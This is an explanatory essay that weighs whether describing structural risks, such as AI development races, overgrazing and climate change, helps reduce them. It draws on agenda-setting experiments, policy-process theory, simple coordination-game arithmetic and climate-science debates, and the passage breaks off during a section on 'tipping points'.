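# Does naming and describing structural risks help to reduce them?

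## What structural risks are, and what it would mean for a description to work

A structural risk arises from how incentives, competition and institutions fit together, rather than from a single accident or wrongdoer. Climate change is a familiar example, because cars and power stations that burn fossil fuel warm the climate even though they work as intended and hardly anyone who uses them means harm. Overfishing and arms races follow a similar pattern. Since about 2019, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the idea to their own field, where companies and states compete to build more capable systems. In much of their work, they name and describe a structural risk without proposing a remedy. People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether such writing helps to reduce it.

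### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought the term into discussions of AI with a short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the habit of classifying every AI risk as either misuse or an accident. In cases of misuse, a person sets out to do harm with the technology, for instance by making deepfakes (realistic but synthetic video or audio) for political disruption. In accidents, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the important causes often came earlier.

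Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of structure is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and one prominent reading is that this helped turn a set of mostly defensive decisions into a very large war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause could look like but proves little about 1914. Their AI example is about nuclear deterrence. If AI let one state find and destroy another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

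A structural risk stays about the same when only one party changes its behaviour, whereas most of a misuse or accident risk goes away if the malicious user is stopped or the engineer is more careful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on advanced AI, uses almost the same test but extends it from one person's behaviour to one system's alignment or safety controls.

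The boundaries between structural risks and other risks are loose. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Because accidents like this one can have structural causes, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. It argues that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk.

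One of the post's authors later went further, commenting that the category mostly adds confusing abstraction. In their view, it was enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or bad incentives, often all at once. Others have kept the idea but changed the name. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, calls much the same thing "systemic risks", so the explanation evidently doesn't depend on the term "structural risks".

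### The arithmetic of a shared pasture

Many structural risks contain a collective action problem, a situation in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. The usual example is a common pasture, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in a 1968 essay. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra animal is worth 10 to its owner but does 15 of damage to the grass, and all ten herders share that damage equally. The owner gains 10 and bears 1.5 of the damage, for a net gain of 8.5. The other nine lose 1.5 each, or 13.5 in total, so the group as a whole loses 5.

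One herder's result, depending on what the other nine do, looks like this:

| | The other nine hold back | The other nine each add an animal |
|---|---|---|
| This herder holds back | 0 | −13.5 |
| This herder adds an animal | +8.5 | −5 |

In either column, adding the animal leaves the herder 8.5 better off. So all ten add one, and each ends up at −5 when each could have had 0. More generally, if an animal brings its owner *b* and does total damage *c*, shared equally among *n* herders, the trap exists whenever *c*/*n* < *b* < *c*. Here, 1.5 < 10 < 15.

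The single-agent test gives the expected answer. Persuading one of the ten herders not to add an animal reduces the damage only from 150 to 135 and leaves that herder 8.5 poorer. A charge of more than 8.5 on each extra animal would remove the reason to add one. Explaining the table to the herders doesn't change the numbers in it, but it might help them agree on the charge. Much of the disagreement about description is about how often it leads to such agreements.

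AI companies face something similar. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, while many of the possible harms fall on third parties. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied such a race in the laboratory and found that participants often chose unsafe development even when the private risk was set at its highest level. This is decent evidence that these incentives affect real people, though an idealised game is very different from a decision by a company's board.

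The table also leaves out liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the trap as conditional because all three can change the payoffs. The table leaves out lobbying too, which could make the trap worse. An anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. If so, competition also weakens the institutions that would have to set the charge.

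### Four kinds of work that often go under one heading

People who write about a structural risk may do any of four things. In the pasture example, one person might coin a name, such as "the grazing trap". Another might explain the mechanism, as the table does. A third might measure the trend by counting animals and recording the height of the grass each year. A fourth might propose a remedy, such as the charge, with a collector and a penalty for hiding cattle.

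These are separate achievements. A name can spread among people who could not reproduce the arithmetic, and there can be good yearly counts without an agreed explanation for them. Robert Entman's account of framing, which *Selection and Salience (Entman)* summarises, makes a similar division. A text may define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgment or recommend a treatment, but it need not do all four.

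The dispute is about naming, explaining and measuring a risk without offering a remedy. One much-discussed example is the gradual loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this risk, described a mechanism and proposed metrics, but conceded that nobody had a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. Explanations and remedies are not completely separate, because a good explanation often suggests a remedy. Anyone who has followed the pasture arithmetic can see that a charge above 8.5 would work, but the arithmetic doesn't show who would collect the money or why the herders would obey.

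Remedies are also scarce because structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. Shah and colleagues, writing as developers, put structural risks outside the scope of their paper for this reason, but they add that some of their technical work could still help regulators.

### From uptake to outcome

For a description to reduce a risk, four things have to happen. First, the term or idea must spread in papers, news, official documents or law, which is called uptake. Second, people who can act on the problem must give it attention they would otherwise have given to something else. Third, some of them must make a different decision. Fourth, that decision must change the outcome, for example by leaving more grass on the pasture or making a disaster less likely.

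People who study research and policy have used scales like this for decades. In *Defining Utilization*, Shafer reproduces a seven-step scale that Knott and Wildavsky published in 1980. It runs from a decision-maker receiving a report to the report changing some aspect of the problem it addressed. Shafer notes that the top of the scale is much harder to reach, and that tracing a change back to its source is especially difficult.

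Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, measured a six-step version by surveying Canadian social scientists. Of the 1,229 who returned usable answers, 868 said they had passed their results to practitioners, 630 said practitioners had cited their work, 460 said it had influenced a decision, and 412, about a third, said practitioners had applied it. The scholars were reporting on their own research, and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to count. The ladder also ends at application, so it doesn't measure whether any problem got smaller.

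Scholars who put more effort into dissemination were more likely to get their results to practitioners and to see them cited. That effort had no detectable connection with whether practitioners tried to adopt the results, let them influence a decision or applied them. Practitioners' receptivity mattered at every step except the last. These are correlations, but they fit the suspicion that publicity mostly helps with the early steps.

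Experiments on individuals show a similar gap. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven climate interventions or to a control text. Material designed to provoke negative emotion raised willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percent, the largest effect in the study. None of the eleven increased the number of trees people earned through a tedious screening task, and several appeared to reduce it, including the negative-emotion material, which would have ranked first if the study had measured only sharing.

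Usually the later effect is smaller but not reversed. The meta-analysis *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a wider review, similarly finds that medium-sized changes in attitudes and intentions produce small changes in behaviour. Most of this research deals with personal conduct, such as exercise and diet, where the person who forms the intention can also carry it out. A minister or chief executive caught in a race has less freedom to do so, so the loss between intention and outcome is probably larger for structural risks, although these studies do not establish this.

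### Compared with what?

Suppose a pamphlet on overgrazing goes round a village in spring, and by autumn the herd is smaller. The pamphlet may have caused this, but so may a drought or a fall in the price of wool. The right comparison is with the same village in the same year without the pamphlet, which nobody can observe. Landry and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of instrumental use, the direct application of research to a decision, by including only decisions "that would not have been made otherwise". They contrast instrumental use with conceptual use, in which research changes how officials understand a problem without settling what they do.

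When a risk is growing, it is harder to tell whether describing it helped, because the danger itself attracts both authors and regulators. A term can then become common around the time a law is passed, without either causing the other. And when several groups describe nearly the same thing under different names, as has happened with structural and systemic risk, much of the discussion would probably have happened without any one paper.

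For AI, it is also hard to observe whether describing structural risks reduces them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as mostly theoretical so far. The absence of disaster therefore cannot show that the warnings worked. Evidence about outcomes has to come largely from older problems with longer records.

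Describing a risk also takes time that could go to other work. An economist who spends a year describing the grazing trap can't spend that year drafting the charge or meeting with herders, so a description that does some good may still be a poor use of the year if the alternative would have done more. In the climate experiment, the interventions that lowered tree planting also took the longest to complete, and Vlasceanu and colleagues suspect that participants had limited time to give. When they adjusted for the minutes spent on each intervention, five of the eleven did better than the control text. The analysis was exploratory, but it shows how a persuasive message can use up the time that acting on it would have taken.

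### The views in dispute

Some hold that describing a structural risk is itself a way to reduce it. People cannot agree on a rule until they agree on what it is for, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe list a sufficiently common definition of the problem among the things norms and institutions need. They also list monitoring and credible punishment, which a description does not supply.

Critics reply that describing a structural risk takes the place of acting on it. Writers and funders have limited time, and a good name for a problem can make them feel they have dealt with it even though the incentives behind it have not changed.

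A harsher charge is that describing structural risks does harm. People who hear that everyone is caught in a race may decide that they can't change the outcome. Or they may race harder because they now expect their rivals to, in which case the description helps cause the behaviour it describes.

Others think that description works only under certain conditions, chiefly when it reaches people who have some power over the payoffs and believe a response would succeed. The pasture arithmetic could help ten herders a great deal if they meet every week and can fine one another, but it would be of little use to them if they never met.

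## The case that describing a risk changes what happens

Describing a risk could reduce it even if the description proposes no remedy. It could draw the attention of people occupied with other things. It could give everyone involved the same name for the danger, which might help them agree to hold back. Or it could persuade people that somebody is responsible for a harm they had blamed on bad luck. Defenders of descriptive work tend to treat these as one argument, but each depends on different facts, and good evidence for one adds little support for the others.

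### Attention

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems the public and officials pay attention to. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first well-known test of this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and found that the ranking of these concerns closely matched the ranking of issues in news coverage. McCombs and Shaw, who published the result in 1972, thought coverage affected which subjects people had on their minds, but did not think it dictated their opinions. Most later comparisons of this kind gave correlations of 0.5 or higher.

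A correlation like that would appear if coverage shaped concern, but also if editors wrote about whatever already worried their readers, or if a war worried both editors and readers. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) pointed out that McCombs and Shaw had compared media coverage with the pooled answers of voters in one community. A decade of similar studies had left researchers divided over which way the causation ran, and some doubted that anyone had shown an effect at all.

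Establishing the direction of causation requires randomizing what the news covers and when. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, after three years of negotiation and trial runs with journalists. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets, including The Nation and Ms. Magazine. For each experiment, they chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, and two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news about it. Two to five outlets then wrote articles on an agreed subject within that area. A coin flip decided whether the articles ran in the first or second week, and the other week served as the comparison.

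The team ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. Outlets published an average of 10.66 articles on the policy area in weeks with the intervention and 7.72 in weeks without. The roughly three extra articles led to 13,166 more Twitter posts about the whole policy area over the week. That increase equals about 62.7 percent of one day's normal volume, or roughly a tenth more than usual across the six days measured. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took, but this shift was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled five or six days.

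This is strong evidence that coverage can cause public discussion, because a coin flip is unaffected by readers' interests. The effect may not have lasted. Views of the articles had fallen by 95.7 percent by the sixth day, and the experiment was designed on the assumption that any effect would mostly be gone within a week. The experiment also measured what people posted, not what ministers or chief executives think about. Most people already know that immigration is a political issue. Three articles about an unfamiliar structural risk might have less effect, or perhaps more, because there would be so little discussion to begin with.

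The shift of 2.3 points does not show that anyone changed their mind, because King and colleagues note that supporters and opponents both posted more, and the supporters' share grew. In later experiments, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) showed about 15,000 visitors to a German news site either true or false stories on crime, unemployment, renewable energy or the gender pay gap. Among people who saw the accurate story on crime in the news section, 68.5 percent afterwards knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one. Attitudes and policy preferences barely moved on any of the four subjects. Participants saw the page only once and answered straight away, so the experiments could not detect slower changes. Still, the results fit the modest version of agenda-setting,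 in which news changes what people know and discuss more readily than what they want done.

If describing a structural risk works by drawing attention to it, a burst of publicity should be followed by more committee hearings, more staff time or more mentions in polls about important problems, compared with similar risks that got no publicity. The argument fails if a term becomes common in papers and newspapers and none of those things changes. So far the experiments support the first step, that publication leads to public discussion.

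### Three streams and a window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, offered an explanation of why attention so often leads to no action. His 1984 book on US federal policy built on the "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as a model in which problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon reduced these to three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people think government should deal with. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists suggest, criticise and rewrite. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

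Major change becomes possible when all three meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that these windows are usually short. Attention can shift to another subject before anyone has worked out what to do about the first, and most windows close unused. Proposals take much longer to develop, because they have to look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to specialists, politicians and the public. People with a favourite proposal therefore often develop it years ahead and wait for a problem to attach it to.

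Descriptive work has a place in this scheme because somebody has to have connected events like floods and market crashes to a wider pattern before they happen. Kingdon thought that on a crowded agenda even a dramatic event may not hold attention unless it reinforces something "already in the back of people's minds". A researcher who spends ten years explaining how competition erodes safety margins may be putting that idea there, so that officials can draw on it when an accident makes them look for a cause.

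But Cairney and Zahariadis explain that, under the same theory, attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, it will be hard to keep their attention on a risk with no known remedy, however well someone describes it. At least one funder seems to have drawn this lesson. The Packard Foundation based its campaign for preschool in California on Kingdon's theory, and Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* explains that the foundation invested in all three of the theory's elements. It paid for proposals as well as for research and communications to frame the problem.

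A fair test would look at what happens after an accident or a change of government, when new rules are easier to pass. If describing a risk helps, risks that somebody had already described well should lead to new rules more often than comparable risks that nobody had. If only having a draft law ready predicts success, the description contributed little by itself. This is hard to test because the risks that attract good descriptions may also attract good drafters.

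### Ten firms and a public name

Sometimes everyone concerned is already paying attention to a risk and still does nothing. They may each be waiting for the others to act. Naming the risk publicly might help by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the risk, knows that the others know, and so on. If a regulator writes privately to ten firms, all ten learn the same fact, but if it reads the letter aloud with all ten in the room, they also learn that the others have heard it.

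Suppose ten firms are developing a risky technology, and each must choose between racing and holding back. A firm that holds back earns 1 for each of the other nine that also holds back, so it earns 9 if they all do. A firm that races earns 6 regardless. If firms hold back when the two choices look equally good, each will hold back only if it expects at least six others to do so.

Now suppose the head of every firm privately becomes convinced that the race is dangerous. None of them mentions it, because doubts look like weakness. Each guesses that each rival has a 50 percent chance of holding back, and so expects 4.5 of the nine to hold back. Since 4.5 is less than 6, all ten race. They earn 6 each when they could have earned 9, and each sees all nine rivals racing and concludes that nobody else was worried.

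Private reassurance has a limited effect. Even if firm A learns that firm B is worried, A still has to predict what B will do, and B will hold back only if it expects six others to, perhaps including A. Suppose instead that someone publishes an account of the race under a memorable name, and the heads of all ten firms discuss it at the same conference, where each can see that the other nine understand it. If each firm then thinks any given rival is 80 percent likely to hold back, up from 50 percent, the expected number of rivals holding back rises to 7.2. The payoffs are the same as before, but holding back is now the better choice, so all ten firms do it, which is more than they expected.

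Publicity makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. A firm that expects everyone else to race should still race, however well it understands the trap. An account that convinced the firms their rivals would never stop would lower the 50 percent. Restraint can also break down after it has begun. If all ten firms are holding back, restraint can survive three defections, because each of the remaining seven still sees six others holding back. After a fourth, each of the remaining six sees only five, so they all have reason to race.

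The argument breaks down completely if racing pays better whatever the others do. Consider a second industry in which a firm that holds back earns the same as before, but a firm that races earns 2 more than it would by holding back:

| Other firms holding back | Earnings from holding back | Earnings from racing, first industry | Earnings from racing, second industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
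| 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 11 |

In the second industry, all ten firms would still prefer universal restraint, which earns them 9 each, to a universal race, which earns them 2 each. But a firm certain that all nine rivals will hold back can earn 11 by racing. It would race whether it put the chance of rivals holding back at 50, 80 or 100 percent. Like the herders on the shared pasture, these firms would need a charge for racing, in this case more than 2, and a shared description of the risk could at most help them agree on it.

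It is often hard for outsiders to tell which of the two industries they are looking at, and what the firms say is unreliable evidence. An honest firm in the first industry would say that it would gladly stop if the others did. A racing firm in the second industry has good reason to say the same, because it earns more for every rival that holds back.

One reason a name can do better than a long explanation is that people can refer to it quickly and expect to be understood. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a way of seeing an issue gains great social power once it is built into a term such as "affirmative action". After people widely accept a term, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch, which named competition that harms everyone after an ancient god, is a popular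 attempt at such a term. However, an established term can also keep out a better one, and firms that use the same word for different fears have less in common than they think.

This arithmetic shows that a name could matter, but not that one ever has. Psychologists have run laboratory tests of whether a game's label changes how people play it, though such a label is simpler than an account of an industry. A more direct test would give the same warning privately to some groups of firms and publicly to others. The common-knowledge argument implies that the public warning should produce more restraint. If it doesn't, or if firms openly agree about the danger year after year and keep racing, then either their payoffs are like the second industry's or the name hasn't changed what they expect of each other. In the first case, there would be little reason to recommend more publicity.

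### From misfortune to responsibility

Attention and coordination both depend on people already seeing the thing described as a problem. *Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) adopts Kingdon's definition, in which a condition becomes a problem when people come to believe that they should do something about it. Many bad conditions never become problems in this sense because people regard them as fate and put up with them.

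The political scientist Deborah Stone studied how that belief changes in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). She argued that political conflict over a harm is largely conflict over its cause, because the cause determines who has to answer for it. She distinguished four kinds of causal story, which are listed in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*. In an accidental story, such as a hurricane, nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm. A mechanical story puts a machine, or people who act like one, between the harm and whoever designed the arrangement. In an inadvertent story, people act deliberately but do not foresee or intend the result.

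How people explain the harm from smoking can change what they expect a government to do about it. If lung disease is seen as bad luck, there is nothing for a government to do. If smokers are thought to bring it on themselves without understanding the danger, the natural response is education. If manufacturers are thought to have sold a product they knew to be deadly, the natural response is regulation or a lawsuit. Cairney and Zahariadis trace a similar range of views over five decades, from tobacco as a popular product that brought in jobs and tax revenue to tobacco as part of a public health "epidemic".

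A structural risk doesn't fit neatly into Stone's scheme, because it may have no culprit. The overgrazed pasture is closest to an inadvertent story, as each herder meant only to feed a family. A herder who has seen the published arithmetic can no longer plead ignorance when adding another animal, but can still plead having no choice. Responsibility then shifts towards whoever could have introduced a grazing charge and did not, perhaps a village council that had always blamed bare grass on the weather. This seems to me the most promising form of the argument for structural risks, but it depends on there being an institution that could plausibly act. Without one, an account of incentives can make the risk seem as far beyond anyone's control as the weather.

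Entman's account of framing explains how a text can bring about such a shift. He wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", in a way that serves one or more of the four purposes described earlier, from defining a problem to recommending a treatment. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman's example is the Cold War frame, which American news used to present foreign civil wars as problems, blame and condemn communist rebels, and recommend support for the other side. He also warned that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that the frame influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to the text.

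What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observed that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news presented two remedies: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Journalists did not treat negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as newsworthy, so it gained few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Describing a problem is therefore never quite neutral between remedies. Calling a risk a "race", for example, makes a truce easier to imagine than a change in who owns the firms.

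Knaggård followed this process in Swedish climate policy from 1975 to 2007, using interviews, official documents and newspaper articles. Her main figure is Bert Bolin, a professor of meteorology with close ties to the Social Democratic government. Bolin worked for years to persuade officials that human emissions were changing the climate and that this was a political matter. He deliberately did not recommend policies, which he thought scientists should leave to others. In the early 1990s other scientists argued that the warming was mostly natural, and politicians elsewhere used that argument to justify doing nothing. By Knaggård's account, Swedish policymakers were also unwilling to act at the time, yet they never used that argument. This suggests that Bolin and his colleagues had convinced them that human emissions were changing the climate.

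Bolin's case is good evidence that a description can take hold, but it also shows a gap between accepting a problem and acting on it. Knaggård counts a framing as successful when people in the political system come to take it as given, which falls far short of reducing emissions. Bolin had advantages that few people who describe risks have. He had a high scientific reputation, he was the first to frame the problem, and he met regularly with civil servants and politicians through government committees. His account implied that emissions should fall, though it didn't specify how, and some descriptions of structural risk give officials less direction than that.

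If describing a risk works by changing how officials define the problem, then officials who accept a new description should start to discuss different remedies and hold different people responsible. Those who stand to be blamed should also fight the description, as tobacco companies would have reason to. If officials adopted the new language throughout their documents but still considered the same options and held the same people responsible, that would count against the argument.

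### How long to wait

In 1986, Bolin's efforts might have looked like a failure. Swedish policymakers had treated climate change as a problem for the future in the 1970s. In 1980 the country voted to phase out nuclear power, and since coal, oil and gas were the obvious replacements, hardly anyone in government wanted to hear about carbon dioxide. Knaggård finds that it was virtually impossible to get the subject seriously considered until the Brundtland report on environment and development came out in 1987. Climate change reached the political agenda in 1988, 13 years after the start of the period she studied.

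Defenders of descriptive work can reasonably ask critics to be similarly patient with newer efforts. They argue that people need to understand a problem before they can judge remedies for it, so a description takes effect late, when its influence is hard to separate from that of other people's work. Kingdon's research gives them some support. In a passage reproduced on *Garbage Can*, a University of Utah page of extracts from his book, he describes specialists floating ideas through papers, lunches, hearings and draft bills. He wrote that the process often takes years and "may be endless". Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use research, likewise emphasised conceptual use, in which research changes how officials think about a problem but seldom leads to a decision that can be credited to the researcher.

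However, Kingdon doesn't support the claim that description has to come first. He rejected the idea that officials identify a problem, consider solutions and then choose one, in that order. Solutions can be older than the problems they are attached to, and they often have to be ready in advance because policy windows close quickly. So the need for patience is a poor reason to delay work on remedies.

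The reply can't be proved wrong when its defenders count every later law as a success and say after every year without one that it is too soon to judge. Kingdon's theory makes this easy, because after any disappointment they can say that the politics stream wasn't ready. Cairney and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to the theory, ask whether researchers can move beyond a flexible metaphor and specify what each element means and causes. They cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, and add that few go into much depth or stay faithful to Kingdon's original concepts.

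Defenders can avoid the trap by saying in advance what they expect to happen. They might predict that within three years officials will use the description in their own documents, and that within six someone will have drafted a proposal that depends on it. They could also name the kind of event, such as a serious accident, that should create an opportunity for change. If such an event happens and nobody with power uses the description, that should count against their claim. The exact dates matter less than setting them beforehand, and slow-moving subjects may need later ones. A defender who can't name any date or event that would change their mind isn't making a testable claim about what descriptions do.

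## The case that description takes the place of action

A critic can accept that Bolin changed how Swedish officials thought about carbon dioxide and still think that most descriptions of structural risks take the place of something better. This complaint combines three charges. Describing a risk uses time and money that could have gone into a remedy. A description that nobody can act on adds nothing to policy. And people who oppose change often welcome another study. Each charge can be true without the others. An account of overgrazing might take only an afternoon to write, yet a reluctant village council could still discuss it instead of acting until the grass is gone.

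### What the next paper costs

As descriptions of a risk accumulate, an author who writes another is more likely to be giving up more useful work. Suppose the first clear account of the grazing trap makes a village ten percentage points more likely to adopt a charge. A second account adds two points and a fifth adds almost nothing, while drafting the rules for the charge would add four. The first author was right to describe the trap, but the second would have helped more by drafting the rules. These figures are invented, but the benefit of each new description probably does fall in roughly this way, because readers who already understand a trap gain little from another explanation.

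The same example can mislead, though. If nobody in the village knows why the grass is disappearing, a draft charge may be useless until someone explains the trap. Description and remedy are then each more useful when the other exists, so it makes little sense to ask which is better on its own.

Critics also suspect that researchers' incentives favour description. A proposed remedy can fail visibly, as when herders reject a grazing charge or cheat on it. A description rarely does, since its author can always say that it needs more time. Researchers who need publications therefore have a reason to write another diagnosis even when a remedy would do more good. This argument is plausible, but it is deduced from incentives. Testing it would require comparing how journals and employers treat diagnoses and proposals of similar quality.

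### A longing to go to Mars

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who helped found the study of policy analysis, held that a policy problem cannot exist without a proposed solution, so describing a difficulty is not enough to identify a problem. "A difficulty is not necessarily a problem," wrote Wildavsky (2018) in *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, a chapter that dates from 1979. His inability to go to Mars was only a longing, because he could do nothing about it. He also held that the solution has to belong to an organisation where somebody has an incentive to carry it out. Hoppe (2018), in *Rules of thumb for problem structuring*, quotes a shorter version, "the solution is part of finding the problem."

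By this standard, "the herders' incentives are destroying the grass" describes a difficulty, which becomes a problem when someone adds that the council could charge 9 for each extra animal and pay someone to count them. Wildavsky's standard is much stricter than Kingdon's, which required only that people believe they should do something.

Wildavsky did not ask for a complete cure. In an introduction to Wildavsky (2018), *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist B. Guy Peters explains that most policies only ease a problem. This matters for structural risks because an author who finds no way to end a race may overlook a rule that would slow it slightly.

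The weakness in Wildavsky's view is that whether something can be done depends on who is reading. A professor at Berkeley could only long for a trip to Mars, but a space agency could treat it as a problem to solve, and authors can't always predict who will read their work. People also have to know about a difficulty before they have a reason to invent a way of dealing with it. Wildavsky held that information is good only if organisations use it to do better. By that standard, Bolin's work was not good for most of the years before Swedish politicians took it up. The test seems more useful as a way for authors to ask which organisation could use their work, and to do what. If no suitable organisation exists, they can at least describe the powers it would need.

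### Who gains from delay

People who would lose money from a grazing charge can admit that the grass is disappearing, call it a serious matter and ask for more analysis. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) collected arguments of this general type, which accept that climate change is real but justify doing little about it. They began with their own observations as social scientists and refined the list using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news from four countries. The final list has twelve arguments, grouped by whether the speaker shifts responsibility to someone else, promotes weak solutions, stresses the downsides of action or gives up.

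The twelve do not include calls for more research. The closest is "all talk, little action", in which a government points to its targets or its record as a reason not to do more. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a British government reply that praised the country's "world-leading record" instead of answering a specific parliamentary question. A government could use a report that names a risk in the same way, but the list only indirectly supports the idea that analysis itself helps to delay action.

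The "free rider" excuse, also on the list, is more awkward for people who describe structural risks. A speaker who uses it refuses to act because others would take advantage. Lamb and colleagues quote the president of the Australian Young Liberals, who said that if Australia stopped emitting altogether, other countries would simply increase their emissions. This is a crude version of the pasture arithmetic. A correct account of a collective action problem gives each party a respectable reason to carry on as before, unless it also explains what they could do together.

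People who want change can also delay it. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, gives the example of campaigners who insist on transformational change and dismiss incremental steps. Writers who trace a risk to the whole structure of an economy may be especially prone to dismissing such steps, because almost any available measure looks small compared with the cause they have identified.

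None of this shows how much delay such arguments have caused. Lamb and colleagues did not measure how common the twelve arguments were or whether they changed anyone's behaviour or policy preferences.

### A strike by climate scientists

Some climate researchers have proposed a halt to further description of the problem. In *The tragedy of climate change science*, Glavovic, Smith and White (2021) called for a moratorium on research that simply documents global warming and failed adaptation to it. They also wanted to halt the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments and for which Glavovic had been an author. The moratorium was to last until governments took urgent, coordinated action.

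Their main evidence was that since the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, governments had come to agree that the science was settled, yet global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 67 percent. They argued that carrying on as before was untenable, and so was adding more social science and advocacy, which showed no sign of producing systemic change in time. They found a moratorium unpalatable but thought it might expose what they called a broken contract between science and society. They pointed to Covid-19, when some governments took drastic action despite incomplete knowledge, as a sign that a lack of knowledge was not what held climate policy back.

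The figure of 67 percent shows that research was not enough to stop emissions rising, but not that it had no effect, because nobody knows how far they would have risen without it. The comparison with Covid-19 is also weaker than it looks, because a country that imposed a lockdown could protect its own people within weeks, whereas a country that cuts emissions pays for the cuts itself and shares the benefit with the whole world. Governments that acted quickly on Covid-19 may therefore still face a collective action problem on emissions.

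*Don't gloss over social science!* (Cologna and Oreskes, 2022) agrees that the world has largely failed to act but rejects the moratorium. It argues that natural scientists have done their job, that powerful political and cultural forces are blocking the response, and that more social science is needed to expose those forces. *A new season for climate change science and praxis?*, a book chapter by Glavovic and others, restates their position and argues that such work has gone on for well over a decade while the political impasse has remained. According to a second-hand account in the forum post *The tragedy of climate change science?*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler raised a more basic objection. He held that the contract requires scientists only to supply results in return for funding, and that policymakers never promised to make the decisions scientists would like.

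The moratorium would also have faced a collective action problem of its own, because scientists who kept working would have collected the grants and publications that others gave up. And governments that ignore research have little reason to fear losing it. The IPCC went on to begin a seventh assessment, so the idea was never tried.

The exchange nonetheless supports one kind of description. Cologna and Oreskes think we know too little about who is blocking action and how, and explaining that means describing incentives and institutions. Glavovic and colleagues' complaint about diminishing returns applies most clearly to further proof that the planet is warming. It may not apply to a risk whose mechanism is still poorly understood.

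### The quarrel over "tipping points"

Even where more research is worthwhile, a popular name can send it in an unhelpful direction. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) made this case against "tipping point", one of the best-known terms in climate science, in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. A tipping point is a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Climate researchers adopted the term in the mid-2000s, partly to create a sense of urgency, and it now appears in more than 2,200 papers.

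Kopp and colleagues first object that the term "tipping point" lumps together unlike things. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying, but very slow by human standards. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice, which people often list as a tipping point, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. Other authors apply the term to falling clean-energy prices and to food waste. The word "point" also suggests more precision than scientists have. One review put the threshold for the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming. In some climate models, the currents collapse in one run and persist in another with identical emissions, so there may be no single threshold.

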